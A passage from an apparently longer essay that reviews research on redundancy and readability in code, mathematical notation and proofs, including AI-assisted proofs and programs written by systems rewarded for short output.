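Whether readers need redundancy depends on the kind. Even the tersest English sentence has a great deal of redundancy in its spelling, grammar and familiar phrases. None of the experiments on reading time or learning tried to remove this kind, so the evidence that readers depend on it is indirect. Adams notes that good readers take in invented words with English-like spelling much more easily than arbitrary letter strings, and Miller and Selfridge found a similar advantage for memory. People can work with text that lacks this redundancy by looking things up, as telegraph clerks did, but they probably need it to read fluently.

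Headings, connectives and restatements are different, because people can read without them. Newcomers to a subject usually learn more when a text includes them. Experts can often supply the missing links themselves, and repeating what they already understand may slow or distract them. For this kind of redundancy, premise 3 should be weakened to the claim that people usually benefit from it, by an amount that depends on what they know. This weakens the argument's conclusion too. A reward for short output won't necessarily produce text that nobody can read. If it removes signposts and explanations but leaves ordinary sentences intact, experts may find the result suitable while beginners can't follow it.

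## Repetition, names and layout in code and mathematical notation

Code allows a closer test of premise 3 than prose does. A programmer can repeat a pattern, choose longer names or add spaces without changing what the program does, so experimenters can vary only how fully the text spells out its content. If the shortest program for a task is long, it can contain almost none of these extras.

### Repetition that readers skim

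In *How programmers read regular code*, the experiment closest to the argument, Jbara and Feitelson used compression to measure repetition. They stripped programs down to their control keywords and indentation, ran gzip, a standard compression program, on what remained, and used the percentage saved as their measure of regularity. They then gave 18 students and two faculty members one program each and tracked the participants' eyes as they worked out what their program did.

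Two image-processing tasks each had a repetitive version and a shorter one. The "median" program calculates the median of the nine values in the three-by-three square around each pixel, and its versions are 53 and 34 lines long. The "diamond" program measures how far an area of identical pixels extends around a point, and its versions are 46 and 26 lines long.

Readers of the repetitive versions explained the programs better, with an average mark of 80.2 out of 100, against 56.1 for readers of the shorter versions (p = 0.028). They had much more code to read but took about as long, 26 minutes on average against 29.

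The eye movements suggest how they managed this. Of the time readers spent looking at the four similar blocks in the repetitive diamond program, 44 per cent went to the first, 27 per cent to the second, 18 per cent to the third and 12 per cent to the fourth. In the median program, which has eight such blocks, the share fell from about 20 per cent for the first to 4 per cent for the last. Readers paid attention again when the median program moved on to something new, so tiredness alone doesn't explain the decline. They had read the early blocks closely and skimmed the rest. One reader said the later blocks would have taken more effort if they had been different.

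Jbara and Feitelson cite work by Moritz Beller and colleagues, who found that the last of several nearly identical lines is the most likely to contain a mistake. Readers who skim that line may miss the mistake.

The study was small, with 11 people reading the repetitive code and nine reading the shorter code. Nearly all the difference came from the diamond program, where the repetitive version's average mark was 92.0 and the shorter version's was 49.1. For the median program, the averages were 66.5 and 65.0. Jbara and Feitelson suggest that the shorter median program was itself fairly regular, and that programmers would recognise the way it sorted numbers.

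The versions also differ in method. The shorter ones first copy the image into a larger grid, so that pixels at the edge have neighbours on every side, while the repetitive ones check for edges as they go. Some readers may have struggled with the copying rather than with the lack of repetition.

*On the Effect of Code Regularity on Comprehension* (Jbara and Feitelson, 2014) reports two larger experiments with mixed results. In one, 39 students each read a repetitive version of one of two image programs and a shorter version of the other. The repetitive versions scored 80.6 against 47.8 when students read them first, and 64.2 against 53.9 when they read them second.

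In the other, 64 students worked on a function that finds the most frequent digits in a number. One version has 125 repetitive lines, another sorts the digits in 48 lines, and the third uses an array to count them in 29 lines. The students had to explain the function, fix bugs in it and add a feature. Overall scores were 50.2 for the repetitive version, 23.0 for the sorting one and 39.4 for the array one. The difference between the 125-line and 29-line versions was not statistically significant, so a program less than a quarter as long may be about as easy to work with.

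Compressed length fits these results better than length on the page. Multiplying the number of lines by the share that gzip could not remove gives a rough compressed length:

| Program | Version | Lines | Saved by gzip | Rough compressed length, in lines | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Repetitive | 125 | 89.7% | 12.9 | 50.2 |
| Digits | Array | 29 | 36.5% | 18.4 | 39.4 |
| Digits | Sorting | 48 | 55.6% | 21.3 | 23.0 |
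| Median | Repetitive | 53 | 79.3% | 11.0 | 66.5 |
| Median | Shorter | 34 | 60.7% | 13.4 | 65.0 |
| Diamond | Repetitive | 46 | 82.8% | 7.9 | 92.0 |
| Diamond | Shorter | 26 | 43.8% | 14.6 | 49.1 |

For each program, the version with the smallest compressed length has the highest score, although it has the most lines. The estimate is crude, since gzip's input was only the keywords and indentation, and seven versions are too few to establish a rule. But the pattern resembles Feldman's finding about categories, in that readers had less to learn in the repetitive programs even though those programs were longer. In an earlier survey, Jbara and Feitelson also found that programmers' complexity ratings for 30 functions from Linux correlated at −0.585 with regularity, but only 0.16 with the number of lines.

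### Names that the machine ignores

In *A Theory of Dual Channel Constraints*, Casalnuovo, Barr and colleagues describe code as having two channels, one with instructions for the machine and one with names and comments, which the machine ignores but programmers read. A shortest program keeps only what the machine needs. This can remove much of the text, since names can make up about a third of the words and symbols in a large program.

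These two lines, based on an example by Hofmeister, Siegmund and Holt in *Shorter Identifier Names Take Longer to Comprehend*, do exactly the same thing:

```
return u == u1 and p == u1
return username == user and password == user
```

Both lines mistakenly compare the password with the stored username, but the mistake is much easier to see in the second. The name `password` isn't redundant in Shannon's sense, because nothing in the first line would let a reader work out that `p` should hold a password. The name records what the programmer intended, so a reader can check the code against it. A shortest program therefore loses useful information as well as redundancy.

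Hofmeister and colleagues asked 72 professional programmers to find mistakes in 15-line functions in which the names were full words, abbreviations such as `rqs` for "request", or single letters in alphabetical order. Programmers found the mistakes 19 per cent faster with words than with abbreviations or letters, which did not differ significantly from each other. The experiment took place online, and the researchers discarded the results of 63 other people, many of whom had too little experience or had been distracted.

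In *Descriptive Compound Identifier Names Improve Source Code Comprehension*, Schankin, Berger and colleagues gave 88 Java programmers a similar task. The programmers found mistakes about 14 per cent faster when the names were longer and more descriptive. The advantage disappeared when they only had to find a syntax error, such as a missing bracket, so the names seem to have helped with understanding rather than scanning. The benefit was clear only for more experienced programmers, whereas headings and connectives in prose mostly help newcomers. A descriptive name may be of little use to someone who doesn't yet know the concept it refers to.

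Two other experiments from the same year as the 19 per cent result found no advantage for full names. Wilson (2021) compares all three in *Abbreviated vs. Full-Word Identifier Names* and suggests that the difference is probably too small to worry about. It would matter more if it carried over to everyday work, because programmers spend between 58 and 70 per cent of their time understanding code, according to estimates cited by Arvan, De Silva and colleagues (2026) in *On the Reliability of Code Comprehension Proxies*.

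The content of a name may matter more than its length. *How Developers Choose Names* (2021) cites evidence that a single letter can convey meaning if it is the right letter, and that misleading names can be worse than meaningless ones. Mathematicians depend on conventions about letters, and usually write n for a whole number and ε for a small positive quantity. A proof that swapped the two letters would be just as valid and just as short, but most mathematicians would find it harder to read.

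### Spaces, indentation and brackets

The spacing in a formula can repeat something the reader already knows. In `2 + 3×4`, the 3 and the 4 are close together, which suggests multiplying them first. The rules of arithmetic require that anyway, so the spacing adds nothing to the formula's meaning.

In *How Abstract Is Symbolic Thought?* (2007), David Landy and Robert Goldstone tested whether such spacing affects readers. People judged whether algebraic equations were valid. Spacing or another visual feature grouped the symbols either in line with the order of operations or against it. People were more accurate when the grouping matched that order, especially if the right answer depended on the order. In *Proximity and Precedence in Arithmetic* (2010), Landy and Goldstone found that people tend to start with the numbers closest together. Someone who sees `2+3 × 4` is therefore more likely to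 add first and get 20 instead of 14.

People also produce this redundancy without being asked. *Formal Notations Are Diagrams* (Landy and Goldstone, 2007) found that when people write arithmetic by hand, their spacing tends to reflect the order of operations, with more room around a plus sign than around a multiplication sign.

Indentation does a similar job in code. In languages such as Java, brackets already mark where each block begins and ends, so the machine ignores indentation. Python uses indentation to mark blocks, but one space per level is enough.

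Experiments on indentation disagree about how much it helps. Richard Miara and colleagues, in *Program Indentation and Comprehensibility* (1983), gave people a Pascal program with indents of zero, two, four or six spaces and found that they understood it best with two or four. Jennifer Bauer and colleagues, in *Indentation: Simply a Matter of Style or Support for Program Comprehension?* (2019), used an eye tracker with 22 participants and found that indentation had no significant effect on how well they understood the code or how much effort they put into reading it.

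Johannes Morzeck and colleagues then found a very large effect in *Indentation in Source Code* (2023). Their 20 participants took 179 per cent longer, or nearly three times as long, to work out the results of Java code without indentation. The task may explain the difference, because the code consisted of conditions inside other conditions. Indentation shows at a glance which lines a reader can skip when a condition is false, and without it the reader has to match up the brackets. Indentation presumably helps less when a task requires people to read every line.

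Layout can also mislead readers. In *What Makes Code Hard to Understand?* (2013), Michael Hansen, Robert Goldstone and Andrew Lumsdaine asked programmers to predict the output of small Python programs. Blank lines inside a loop made people more likely to think its last line came after the loop, although Python ignores blank lines. Readers evidently treat layout as information about a program's structure, so extra space helps only if it matches that structure.

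### When terse notation is easier

Sometimes the shorter text is easier to use. In the ninth century, al-Khwarizmi wrote algebra entirely in words. One of his problems is to find a square which, together with ten of its roots, makes 39. In modern notation, this is x² + 10x = 39. Someone who knows the notation can rearrange the equation without keeping a whole sentence in mind.

In *Trade-Offs Between Grounded and Abstract Representations* (2008), Kenneth Koedinger, Martha Alibali and Mitchell Nathan gave college students problems written both as equations and as short stories. Students did better with the stories when the problems were simple, but better with the equations when the unknown quantity appeared twice, which makes it harder to work backwards from the answer step by step.

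Kenneth Iverson, who invented the programming language APL, made the best-known case for terse notation in *Notation as a Tool of Thought*, the lecture for the 1979 Turing Award. Iverson argued that good notation is economical, keeps details out of the way, suggests new results and makes proofs easier. APL has a symbol for each of many common operations on lists. `⍳N` is the list of whole numbers from 1 to N, `+/` adds up a list, `⌽` reverses it, and `N⍴N+1` is a list with N copies of the number N + 1. Iverson used these symbols to prove the formula for the sum of the first N whole numbers:

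```
+/⍳N
+/⌽⍳N
((+/⍳N)+(+/⌽⍳N))÷2
(+/((⍳N)+(⌽⍳N)))÷2
(+/(N⍴N+1))÷2
((N+1)×N)÷2
```

Every line has the same value as the one above it. Reversing a list doesn't change its sum, so the average of the two sums is still the original sum. Adding the list to its reverse, item by item, makes each item N + 1. For N = 5, adding 1 2 3 4 5 to 5 4 3 2 1 gives 6 6 6 6 6, which sums to 30, and half of that is 15.

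A program with loops would need several lines for each of these steps. In APL each step fits on one line, so a reader can compare each line with the next and see what has changed. The comparison depends on repetition that a compressor would remove, such as the `⍳N` in each of the first four lines. Because the symbols are short, the page has room for this repetition, which makes the proof easy to follow.

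Iverson argued from examples such as this one, not from experiments on readers. The notation is short only for someone who has learned it. In terms of conditional complexity, APL moves part of the description into the reader's memory, as the handbook of materials did. The symbols are worth learning because each has a general meaning that readers can reuse. The `v%3` in the golfed solution to puzzle 261 is just as short, but it relies on an accident of arithmetic, so working it out doesn't help a reader understand the next program.

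### Does predictability explain these effects?

Surprisal may partly explain the repetition results. Once readers have understood the first of four similar blocks, the others contain few surprises. Familiar names and standard layouts are predictable too, and people read prose faster when they can predict the words.

*Does Surprisal Predict Code Comprehension Difficulty?* (Casalnuovo, Devanbu and Morgan, 2020) tested whether the same is true of code. The researchers took 64 lines from Java projects and rewrote each without changing what it does, for example by swapping the two sides of an addition or adding unnecessary brackets. They used a language model to measure the surprisal of both versions. They then asked programmers to work out what the code would produce, showing each person only one version of a line, and analysed the answers of 111 people.

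Correct answers took an average of 21.8 seconds for the more predictable versions of the code and 23.3 seconds for the less predictable ones, a difference of about 7 per cent. People also seemed to make more mistakes with the less predictable code, but the data were too uncertain to confirm this. When Casalnuovo and colleagues (2020) offered programmers two equivalent expressions, the programmers tended to prefer the one that was more predictable according to a language model.

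In some cases, however, predictability and ease of reading went in opposite directions. These two expressions mean the same to the machine:

```
(2.0 / sampleSize) * (prediction - lb)
2.0 / sampleSize * (prediction - lb)
```

The second expression was more predictable to the language model, but only 57.1 per cent of people worked it out correctly, compared with 93.1 per cent for the first. Without the first pair of brackets, readers have to remember that Java does division and multiplication from left to right. In another line, which controlled a loop, adding brackets raised the surprisal but made people 26 seconds faster. Casalnuovo and colleagues picked these cases because they were the most extreme of the 64, and only about 28 people saw each version, so chance may have exaggerated the differences.

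The brackets are a small example of Bennett's buried redundancy. Surprisal doesn't measure the work they save readers, because it is low when an expression takes a form that programmers often write, even if the expression still takes work to interpret.

Eye movements give less support to the idea that surprisal makes code hard to read. *Investigating the Relationship Between Surprisal and Processing in Programming Languages* (Dodd, Reese and Morgan, 2024) analysed eye-tracking recordings of 147 programmers reading short Java programs. Surprisal had no significant effect on how long the programmers looked at each word or symbol. They looked back less often from surprising items, whereas readers of prose look back more often. This is weak evidence that surprisal has no effect, because the programs had only 11 to 22 lines and contained few surprises, and the eye tracker may not have been precise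 enough to separate neighbouring words.

The kind of word mattered more. Readers averaged 561 milliseconds on names and similar content words, and 328 on the language's fixed keywords. The content words were slightly longer, but the difference remained after Dodd and colleagues allowed for length. Programmers therefore spend much of their reading time on words that would be single letters in a shortest program.

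### How far to trust the measurements

All these experiments had to measure understanding indirectly, by timing people, marking their explanations, counting the bugs they found or asking them how hard the code was. *40 Years of Designing Code Comprehension Experiments* (2022) uses the experiment on full words and abbreviations to show how many choices go into such a study. Different participants, code or tasks might each have changed the result.

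Arvan and colleagues tested how well 14 common measures of code difficulty agree with expert judgement. Five professional software engineers ranked eight pieces of Java code by difficulty, revising their rankings over three rounds after seeing anonymous summaries of the others' views. The researchers then gave the same code to 44 students. The best measure was the time students took to work out the code's output for a given input, which had a correlation of 0.86 with the experts' ranking. The correlation was 0.71 for the time they took to summarise what the code did, 0.50 for their own ratings of the code's difficulty, and 0.64 for their ratings of the tasks' difficulty. Questions about syntax, such as whether a certain name appeared in a condition, were useless or misleading, with correlations of −0.21 for time and −0.37 for accuracy.

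These results make the case for repetition less certain. Jbara and Feitelson's eye-tracking study found a difference in the marks given to people's explanations but not in the time people took. Arvan and colleagues found that marks are a weaker guide to difficulty than time. Marks may miss real differences, so the similar scores for the two median programs don't prove that the programs were equally easy. Marks also depend on who gives them. In Jbara and Feitelson's study, the first two graders sometimes disagreed widely, and a third had to settle the mark.

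The surprisal evidence and the largest indentation effect rest on firmer measurements, because both experiments timed people as they worked out what code would do. The experiments on names timed people as they looked for mistakes, a task that Arvan and colleagues didn't include. Their comparison used only eight pieces of code, too few to establish the exact order of the measures.

Automatic measures have done worse. *Automatically Assessing Code Understandability* (2017) tested whether 121 indicators, including properties of the code, its documentation and the programmer's experience, tracked how well 46 people understood the code. None captured understanding well. In *From Absolute to Relative Code Comprehensibility Prediction*, De Silva, Kellogg and Chaparro (2026) trained ten types of model on 12,540 human measurements of 150 pieces of Java code. The models often did no better than simple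 guessing at predicting how easy a single piece of code would be to understand.

The same types of model did much better at comparing two pieces of code. They beat simple guessing in 96.8 per cent of the tests when predicting which piece people in general would find easier, or whether there was little difference. Their predictions about individual programmers were less consistent. Even the successful comparisons depended on training data from human readers.

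## Signposting and omission in proofs written for people

A proof written for people usually contains sentences that a proof checker could ignore, and leaves out steps that a proof checker would require. One short theorem shows both. It says that there are infinitely many primes of the form 4k + 3, such as 3, 7, 11, 19 and 23, which leave a remainder of 3 when you divide them by 4. A bare proof takes one paragraph:

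> Suppose that 3, p₂, …, pₙ are all the primes of the form 4k + 3. Let M = 4p₂⋯pₙ + 3. None of p₂, …, pₙ divides M, since each leaves remainder 3, and 3 does not divide M, since it does not divide 4p₂⋯pₙ. M is odd, so all its prime factors have the form 4k + 1. Since (4j + 1)(4k + 1) = 4(4jk + j + k) + 1, M has that form too. But M has the form 4k + 3, a contradiction.

With signposts, the proof is well over twice as long. A checker could do without everything in italics:

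> *The plan is to assume that there are only finitely many such primes and construct a number M for which two claims hold. Claim A: no prime on the list divides M. Claim B: some prime of the form 4k + 3 divides M. Together they give a prime that is missing from the list.*
>
> Suppose that 3, p₂, …, pₙ are all the primes of the form 4k + 3. *Four times their product plus 1, much as in Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes, would satisfy Claim A but perhaps not Claim B. Adding 3 instead satisfies Claim B, but then 3 divides M. Leaving 3 out of the product solves this.* Let M = 4p₂⋯pₙ + 3.
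>
> *Claim A.* None of p₂, …, pₙ divides M, since each leaves remainder 3, and 3 does not divide M, since it does not divide 4p₂⋯pₙ.
>
> *Claim B.* M is odd, so each of its prime factors has the form 4k + 1 or 4k + 3. They cannot all have the form 4k + 1, because (4j + 1)(4k + 1) = 4(4jk + j + k) + 1, so M would have that form too, and M has the form 4k + 3.
>
> So some prime of the form 4k + 3 divides M and is not on the list, a contradiction. *(Remember that we assumed the list was complete.)*
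>
> *For example, if the list were 3, 7, 11 and 19, M would be 4 × 7 × 11 × 19 + 3 = 5,855. This is 5 × 1,171, and 1,171 is a prime of the form 4k + 3 that is not on the list.*

The plain text is a complete proof. The italics give the plan, name two intermediate claims, explain the odd choice of M and illustrate it with numbers. A reader with enough time could work out the italicized parts from the plain text, so they are buried redundancy in Bennett's sense.

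### Proposals for structured proofs

The mathematics educator Uri Leron used this theorem in 1983 to illustrate "structured proofs", which present an argument in levels. Level 1 gives the plan, Level 2 carries out each part, and lower levels supply details, such as the fact about products of numbers of the form 4k + 1. A passage between levels, called an "elevator", may explain a choice such as that of M. Leron wanted readers to grasp the main ideas before the details, but knew of no way to prove that the format helped. Other educators recommended it anyway, and some wrote as if its benefits were established, according to Fuller, Weber and colleagues (2014), in *Comprehending Structured Proofs*.

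The computer scientist Leslie Lamport wanted structure mainly to prevent mistakes. In *How to Write a Proof*, Lamport recalls getting lost in "a maze of details" when writing ordinary proofs about computer systems, and borrowing a remedy from programming. A proof in Lamport's style is a numbered list of steps, each with its own proof underneath, which may be another numbered list. Lamport's rule of thumb is to keep adding levels until the statements at the bottom are obvious, and then add one more.

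Lamport (1993) thought Leron's proofs were no better than conventional ones at avoiding errors. Most mathematicians who saw a detailed hierarchical proof objected that they didn't want to read all those details. Lamport answered that the levels let readers stop wherever they like. His later essay, *How to write a 21st century proof*, draws on twenty years of experience writing such proofs, not on tests with readers.

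### What the tests found

Fuller and colleagues tested Leron's previously untested proposal. They first interviewed 18 students who had read structured proofs, and 14 complained that the proofs jumped around. In the structured proof about primes, the two claims about M are in Level 1, their proofs are in Level 2 and the fact about products is in Level 3. One student drew arrows between the levels to keep track.

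Five students liked the opening summary and four didn't. It seemed to help mainly those who already knew the method of proof, and one student could make sense of Level 1 of the primes proof only after reading Level 2. Prior knowledge may explain why a plan can fail where a title succeeds. The title "Washing clothes" helped people remember Bransford and Johnson's vague passage because they knew what washing clothes involves, but a plan in unfamiliar terms gives readers little they can connect to what they know.

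Fuller and colleagues then tested 300 mathematics students from leading American universities online. Each student read either the primes proof or a calculus proof that x³ + 5x = 3x² + sin x has no solution except zero, in a linear or a structured version. They answered questions without looking back at the proof:

| Question | Primes, linear | Primes, structured | Calculus, linear | Calculus, structured |
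|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the better summary | 67% | 74% | 63% | 76% |
| Adapt the idea to another problem | 45% | 38% | 61% | 53% |
| Say how the proof justifies or uses a claim | 54% | 40% | 85% | 84% |
| Apply the proof to an example or diagram | 91% | 63% | 69% | 78% |

(The calculus figures in the third row average two questions.) Only two differences were statistically significant. Readers of the structured calculus proof were better at choosing a summary, and readers of the structured primes proof were worse at applying it to an example. The calculus improvement only just reached significance (p = 0.043), and with nine questions there was roughly a one-in-three chance of at least one such result by luck. The primes drop, from 91 to 63 per cent, is larger. Fuller and colleagues suggest that the linear version gave students a procedure they could follow step by step, while the structured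 one scattered it.

Explaining the structured format beforehand made students like it more but didn't raise their scores. Students also rated their understanding about the same whichever version they read. The test put structured proofs at a disadvantage, since the students had years of practice with linear proofs and almost none with structured ones. Some reviewers also thought the structure of the primes proof was needlessly complicated.

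Lara Alcock's "e-Proofs" presented proofs on a computer screen in the usual order, highlighted the logical connections between their parts, and explained those connections on request. Fuller and colleagues report that in a 2010 trial by Somali Roy, Alcock and Matthew Inglis, students who used an e-Proof in real analysis did no better on an immediate or a later test than students who read the same proof as ordinary text. The e-Proof students did significantly worse on both tests than students who saw the proof in a lecture.

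An eye-tracking study suggests what these aids may have missed. In *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs* (2012), Inglis and Alcock tracked the eyes of 12 mathematicians and 18 first-year students as they judged whether short arguments were valid proofs. The students spent a larger share of their time on surface features such as formulas. The mathematicians looked back and forth between consecutive lines more often, apparently to work out the unstated reason one followed from the other. Even the mathematicians sometimes disagreed about whether an argument was valid.

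Mark Hodds, Alcock and Inglis therefore tried to improve how students read proofs without changing the proofs. In *Self-Explanation Training Improves Proof Comprehension* (2014), they gave students a short booklet that taught them to explain each line to themselves, using earlier lines and what they already knew. Trained students understood proofs better than untrained ones and moved their eyes between lines more. In a lecture-hall experiment, trained students still had an advantage about three weeks later.

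These few studies covered only a few short proofs, but they provide little evidence that adding signposts reliably makes a proof easier to understand. Teaching readers to fill gaps produced the clearest gain.

### What writers leave out

A checker would reject the bare proof about primes. The proof relies on every whole number above 1 being a product of primes, and on p₂, …, pₙ all being greater than 3. It also extends a rule about products of two numbers to products of any length. A formal proof must prove these facts or cite them from a library.

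N. G. de Bruijn, who created the early proof language Automath, noticed that careful mathematics grew by a fairly constant factor, perhaps 10 or 20, when someone translated it into Automath. Wiedijk, in *The De Bruijn Factor*, named the ratio after de Bruijn and proposed measuring it on compressed files, so that long names and spaces count for little. One example is Edmund Landau's book on the foundations of arithmetic:

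| | Ordinary text | Automath | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncompressed | 189 kB | 736 kB | 3.9 |
| Compressed with gzip | 42 kB | 155 kB | 3.7 |

Gzip shrank both versions to a little over a fifth of their original size. By this rough measure, the formal version is longer because it spells out more, not because it is more repetitive.

Wiedijk's web page *The "de Bruijn factor"* lists ten such measurements, ranging from 0.44 to 8.8, with six between 3.1 and 4.1. In a Zulip Chat Archive discussion (2020), a Lean user measured about 5.1 for another proof. The growth is uneven within a single project. In *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory* (2026), a chapter grew from about 240 lines to 650, but one four-line proof became 40 lines. Arguments that needed new supporting lemmas grew the most.

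The factor depends on how much the checker's library already contains. Koutsoukou-Argyraki and Paulson (2026), in *A Formalisation of a Special Case of the Union-Closed Conjecture in Isabelle/HOL*, give a formal proof that is slightly smaller, after compression, than the paper it came from. The comparison is too favourable to the formal proof because the paper includes a bibliography and a review of earlier work, but the formal proof also includes a final step that the paper leaves out. They credit the small size to good automation and an existing library of background results.

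Lean's library already contains Dirichlet's theorem, which covers primes of the form 4k + 3 and many other forms. A Lean proof of the theorem about primes could therefore just cite Dirichlet's theorem, in a line or two. This proof would be valid and much shorter than either version above, but it would not show a student why the theorem is true.

Proofs written for people also rely on a library, which is what readers remember. *Almost all primes are partially regular* (2026) describes turning a Lean proof by the AI system AxiomProver into a paper, and notes that mathematicians can usually make such a proof much shorter because they share background and standard arguments that cannot be assumed in Lean. In terms of conditional complexity, an ordinary proof is short given what its readers know.

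To make a proof readable, a writer may therefore need to add the reason for choosing M, which could take a reader an hour to find, and omit the proof that whole numbers have prime factors, which the reader learned at school. Ayala-Rincón and Silva, in *Why We Need Structured Proofs in Mathematics*, note that too little justification leaves readers to fill gaps, while too much can hide the "big picture". The right amount of justification depends on the reader, so nobody can determine it from the length of the proof.

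### Redundancy as protection against error

Mathematicians can usually tell which proofs are right, even though omission seems to make proofs less trustworthy. Avigad (2020), in *Reliability of mathematical inference*, considers a reader who has a 1 per cent chance of misjudging each step of a formal proof. The chance of judging every step correctly is about 37 per cent for 100 steps and less than 2 per cent for 400. An informal proof gives its reader even less to check.

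Avigad explains that mathematicians use several strategies together. One is to minimize the information a reader has to process, which makes an informal proof "a form of data compression". Another is to make errors easy to see. Avigad recalls a talk by Jon Borwein about a computer program that added nonnegative terms and returned a negative total. Borwein thought it was good that the mistake was so obvious, because a plausible wrong answer might have gone unnoticed. The total could not be negative, so its sign added no information about the answer, but it exposed the error, as check digits do in telegraph codes.

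Mathematicians also provide more than one way to reach a conclusion. If three independent arguments for a claim each have a 25 per cent chance of failing, all three fail only one time in 64. Avigad acknowledges that including alternative arguments conflicts with minimizing information, but thinks they are often worth the space. Dividing a proof into lemmas serves both aims, because a reader can use a lemma without keeping its proof in mind, and if that proof turns out to be wrong, someone can often repair it without changing the rest of the argument.

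Viteri and DeDeo's *Explosive Proofs of Mathematical Truths* (2020) models how such connections might affect belief. Suppose again that each step has a 1 per cent chance of error. A single chain of 100 steps fails 63 per cent of the time. If the same 100 steps form two independent chains of 50, either of which is enough to prove the result, both fail only 16 per cent of the time.

Real proofs have many more connections, because they refer back to the same claims in different places. In the model, a reader keeps reconsidering each claim, and tends to believe it if they believe the claims that support it and those that follow from it. A conclusion can therefore support the premises it was derived from. For example, a proof from axioms that 1 + 1 = 2 increases our confidence in the axioms more than in the sum.

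Viteri and DeDeo applied the model to 48 formal proofs in Coq, a system similar to Lean, and to four texts written for people. The network for the proof that the real numbers are uncountable has 14,574 claims. A chain that long with a 1 per cent chance of error per step would almost certainly contain an error, but the model's average degree of belief in the theorem was 0.996. Support fades exponentially with distance along any one path, but the number of paths in a well-connected network can also grow exponentially. Once the error rate is low enough, belief in such a network jumps from uncertainty to near certainty, which can't happen in a single chain.

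Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem reached only 0.941. Viteri and DeDeo think this is partly because a text written for people doesn't mention a common lemma every time it relies on it, so the network on the page has fewer links. An expert who supplies the missing links may well be more confident than the model suggests.

The model describes belief rather than truth, and Viteri and DeDeo warn that readers could be just as confident in a faulty proof. They also simulated readers rather than testing real ones. Still, the model helps show which connections a reward for brevity would put at risk. A shortest proof would keep a lemma with many uses, since it shortens the proof as well as tying it together, but would drop an alternative argument or a check on an example, since these add length without saving any.

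### A counterexample that needed an explanation

The Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939, concerns maps that use polynomial formulas to send each point to another point. The map's Jacobian, calculated from these formulas, measures how much the map stretches or shrinks volume near each point. If the Jacobian is a constant other than zero, two different points that are close enough together never land in the same place. The conjecture was that such a map is always reversible, so distant points never land in the same place either.

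In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample in three dimensions, found with the AI model Claude Fable:

```
F(x, y, z) = ( (1+xy)³z + y²(1+xy)(4+3xy),
               y + 3x(1+xy)²z + 3xy²(4+3xy),
               2x − 3x²y − x³z )
```

The announced counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture has a Jacobian determinant of −2 everywhere, but it sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) to the same point, (−1/4, 0, 0). A report reposted by Human Progress as *AI Helps Disprove 87-Year-Old Mathematical Conjecture* gives its length as 216 characters. Checking it takes a short calculation. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) verifies it in the proof assistant Isabelle and notes that Lean checks appeared on the day of the announcement.

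The calculation showed that the formula worked but not why. The mathematician Terence Tao set out to explain why in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on the blog What's new. Tao wrote that the construction in its original form looked like a "massive miracle". The Jacobian of a map with formulas this complicated could have 1,329 coefficients besides the constant one, all of which have to be zero.

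Tao began by dividing the problem into three goals. The map must keep nearby points apart, it must send some distant points to the same place, and the space it starts from must be equivalent to ordinary three-dimensional space. The formula meets all three at once, so a reader can't see which part of it serves which goal.

Tao then showed that the map comes from multiplying polynomials. A cubic such as (t − 1)(t − 2)(t − 3) can be written as a linear polynomial times a quadratic in three ways, one for each choice of linear factor. Multiplication therefore sends three different pairs to the same cubic, which achieves the second goal.

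For the first goal, Tao added an equation that keeps the root of the linear polynomial apart from the roots of the quadratic. The equation also rules out doubling one polynomial and halving the other, which would leave the product unchanged. A small change to the cubic then moves its roots only slightly, so it remains clear which root belongs to the linear polynomial. Nearby pairs of polynomials therefore have different products.

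That leaves a four-dimensional space, and fixing one coefficient of the cubic reduces it to three dimensions. This space is equivalent to ordinary space, as the third goal requires, and a change of coordinates recovers the original formula. Tao could confirm the equivalence by calculation but had no completely satisfactory geometric explanation for it.

The explanation is dozens of times longer than the counterexample. A reader with unlimited time could have worked it out from the formula, so it adds very little information in Kolmogorov's sense. It shows where the formula came from and what each part is for, much as the italics in the primes proof explain the choice of M. Tao also wrote it for a particular kind of reader, using the notation of analysis and avoiding most of the machinery of algebraic geometry.

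### Too long or too terse?

People found the Jacobian counterexample hard to understand because it was so terse. They more often complain that formal proofs by AI are too long. In November 2026, *Calabi-Yau at 50* reported that Claude had completed a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days, using about fourteen million lines. Wiles's paper is about 110 pages long, though it relies on many other papers.

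Aryal (2026), in *Studying proof data with proof theory*, compared 96 projects from OpenAI's library of AI-written mathematics with mathlib, Lean's main library. Aryal measured how much shorter a proof could become if its author proved each repeated piece once and reused it, and how much of that reduction the author had already achieved. Mathlib's proofs achieved 73 per cent of the possible reduction and OpenAI's achieved 31 per cent. Among proofs that don't call any automatic tools, the figures were 86 and 55 per cent. OpenAI's proofs therefore repeat more argument than necessary, but most of their extra length came from heavier use of automatic tools.

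Aryal also found that 40 per cent of OpenAI's proofs were larger with their intermediate claims than without them, compared with 13 per cent of mathlib's. Aryal describes such claims as doing no work, referring to the proof that Lean checks. The measurements don't show whether a claim helps a reader. Claims A and B also make the signposted proof about primes longer.

Wolfram had a different complaint about the proof for Boolean algebra. Its lemmas were unfamiliar, and shortening the proof didn't help. Pressure to be brief might well improve OpenAI's proofs by removing repeated arguments. But the Jacobian counterexample was already very short, and readers could understand it only after someone made it longer.

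## What systems produce when they are rewarded for short output

The argument implies that if designers reward a system for the shortest output, people will not be able to read what it writes. Researchers have already put several kinds of AI system under pressure to be brief, including systems that compress code, write out their reasoning or shorten formal proofs. Their results suggest, more specifically, that mild pressure may remove clutter and expose structure that different parts of a text share, while strong pressure may also remove names, steps and reminders.

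### Shared code with and without names

*LILO* (Grand, Wong and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that writes small programs and then compresses them. Its tasks were to edit text, answer questions about scenes of simple objects, and draw figures. After solving some tasks, the system searched its solutions for shared pieces of code and turned some into functions, choosing them to minimize the combined length of the functions and all the programs rewritten to use them. This is the two-part sum of minimum description length, with the functions in place of the hypothesis.

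One piece that kept recurring in the string tasks was

```
(or 'a' (or 'e' (or 'i' (or 'o' 'u'))))
```

which matches any vowel. Compression had found a concept that many programs shared. But the compressor called the new function `fn_42`, because it had no way to choose a better name.

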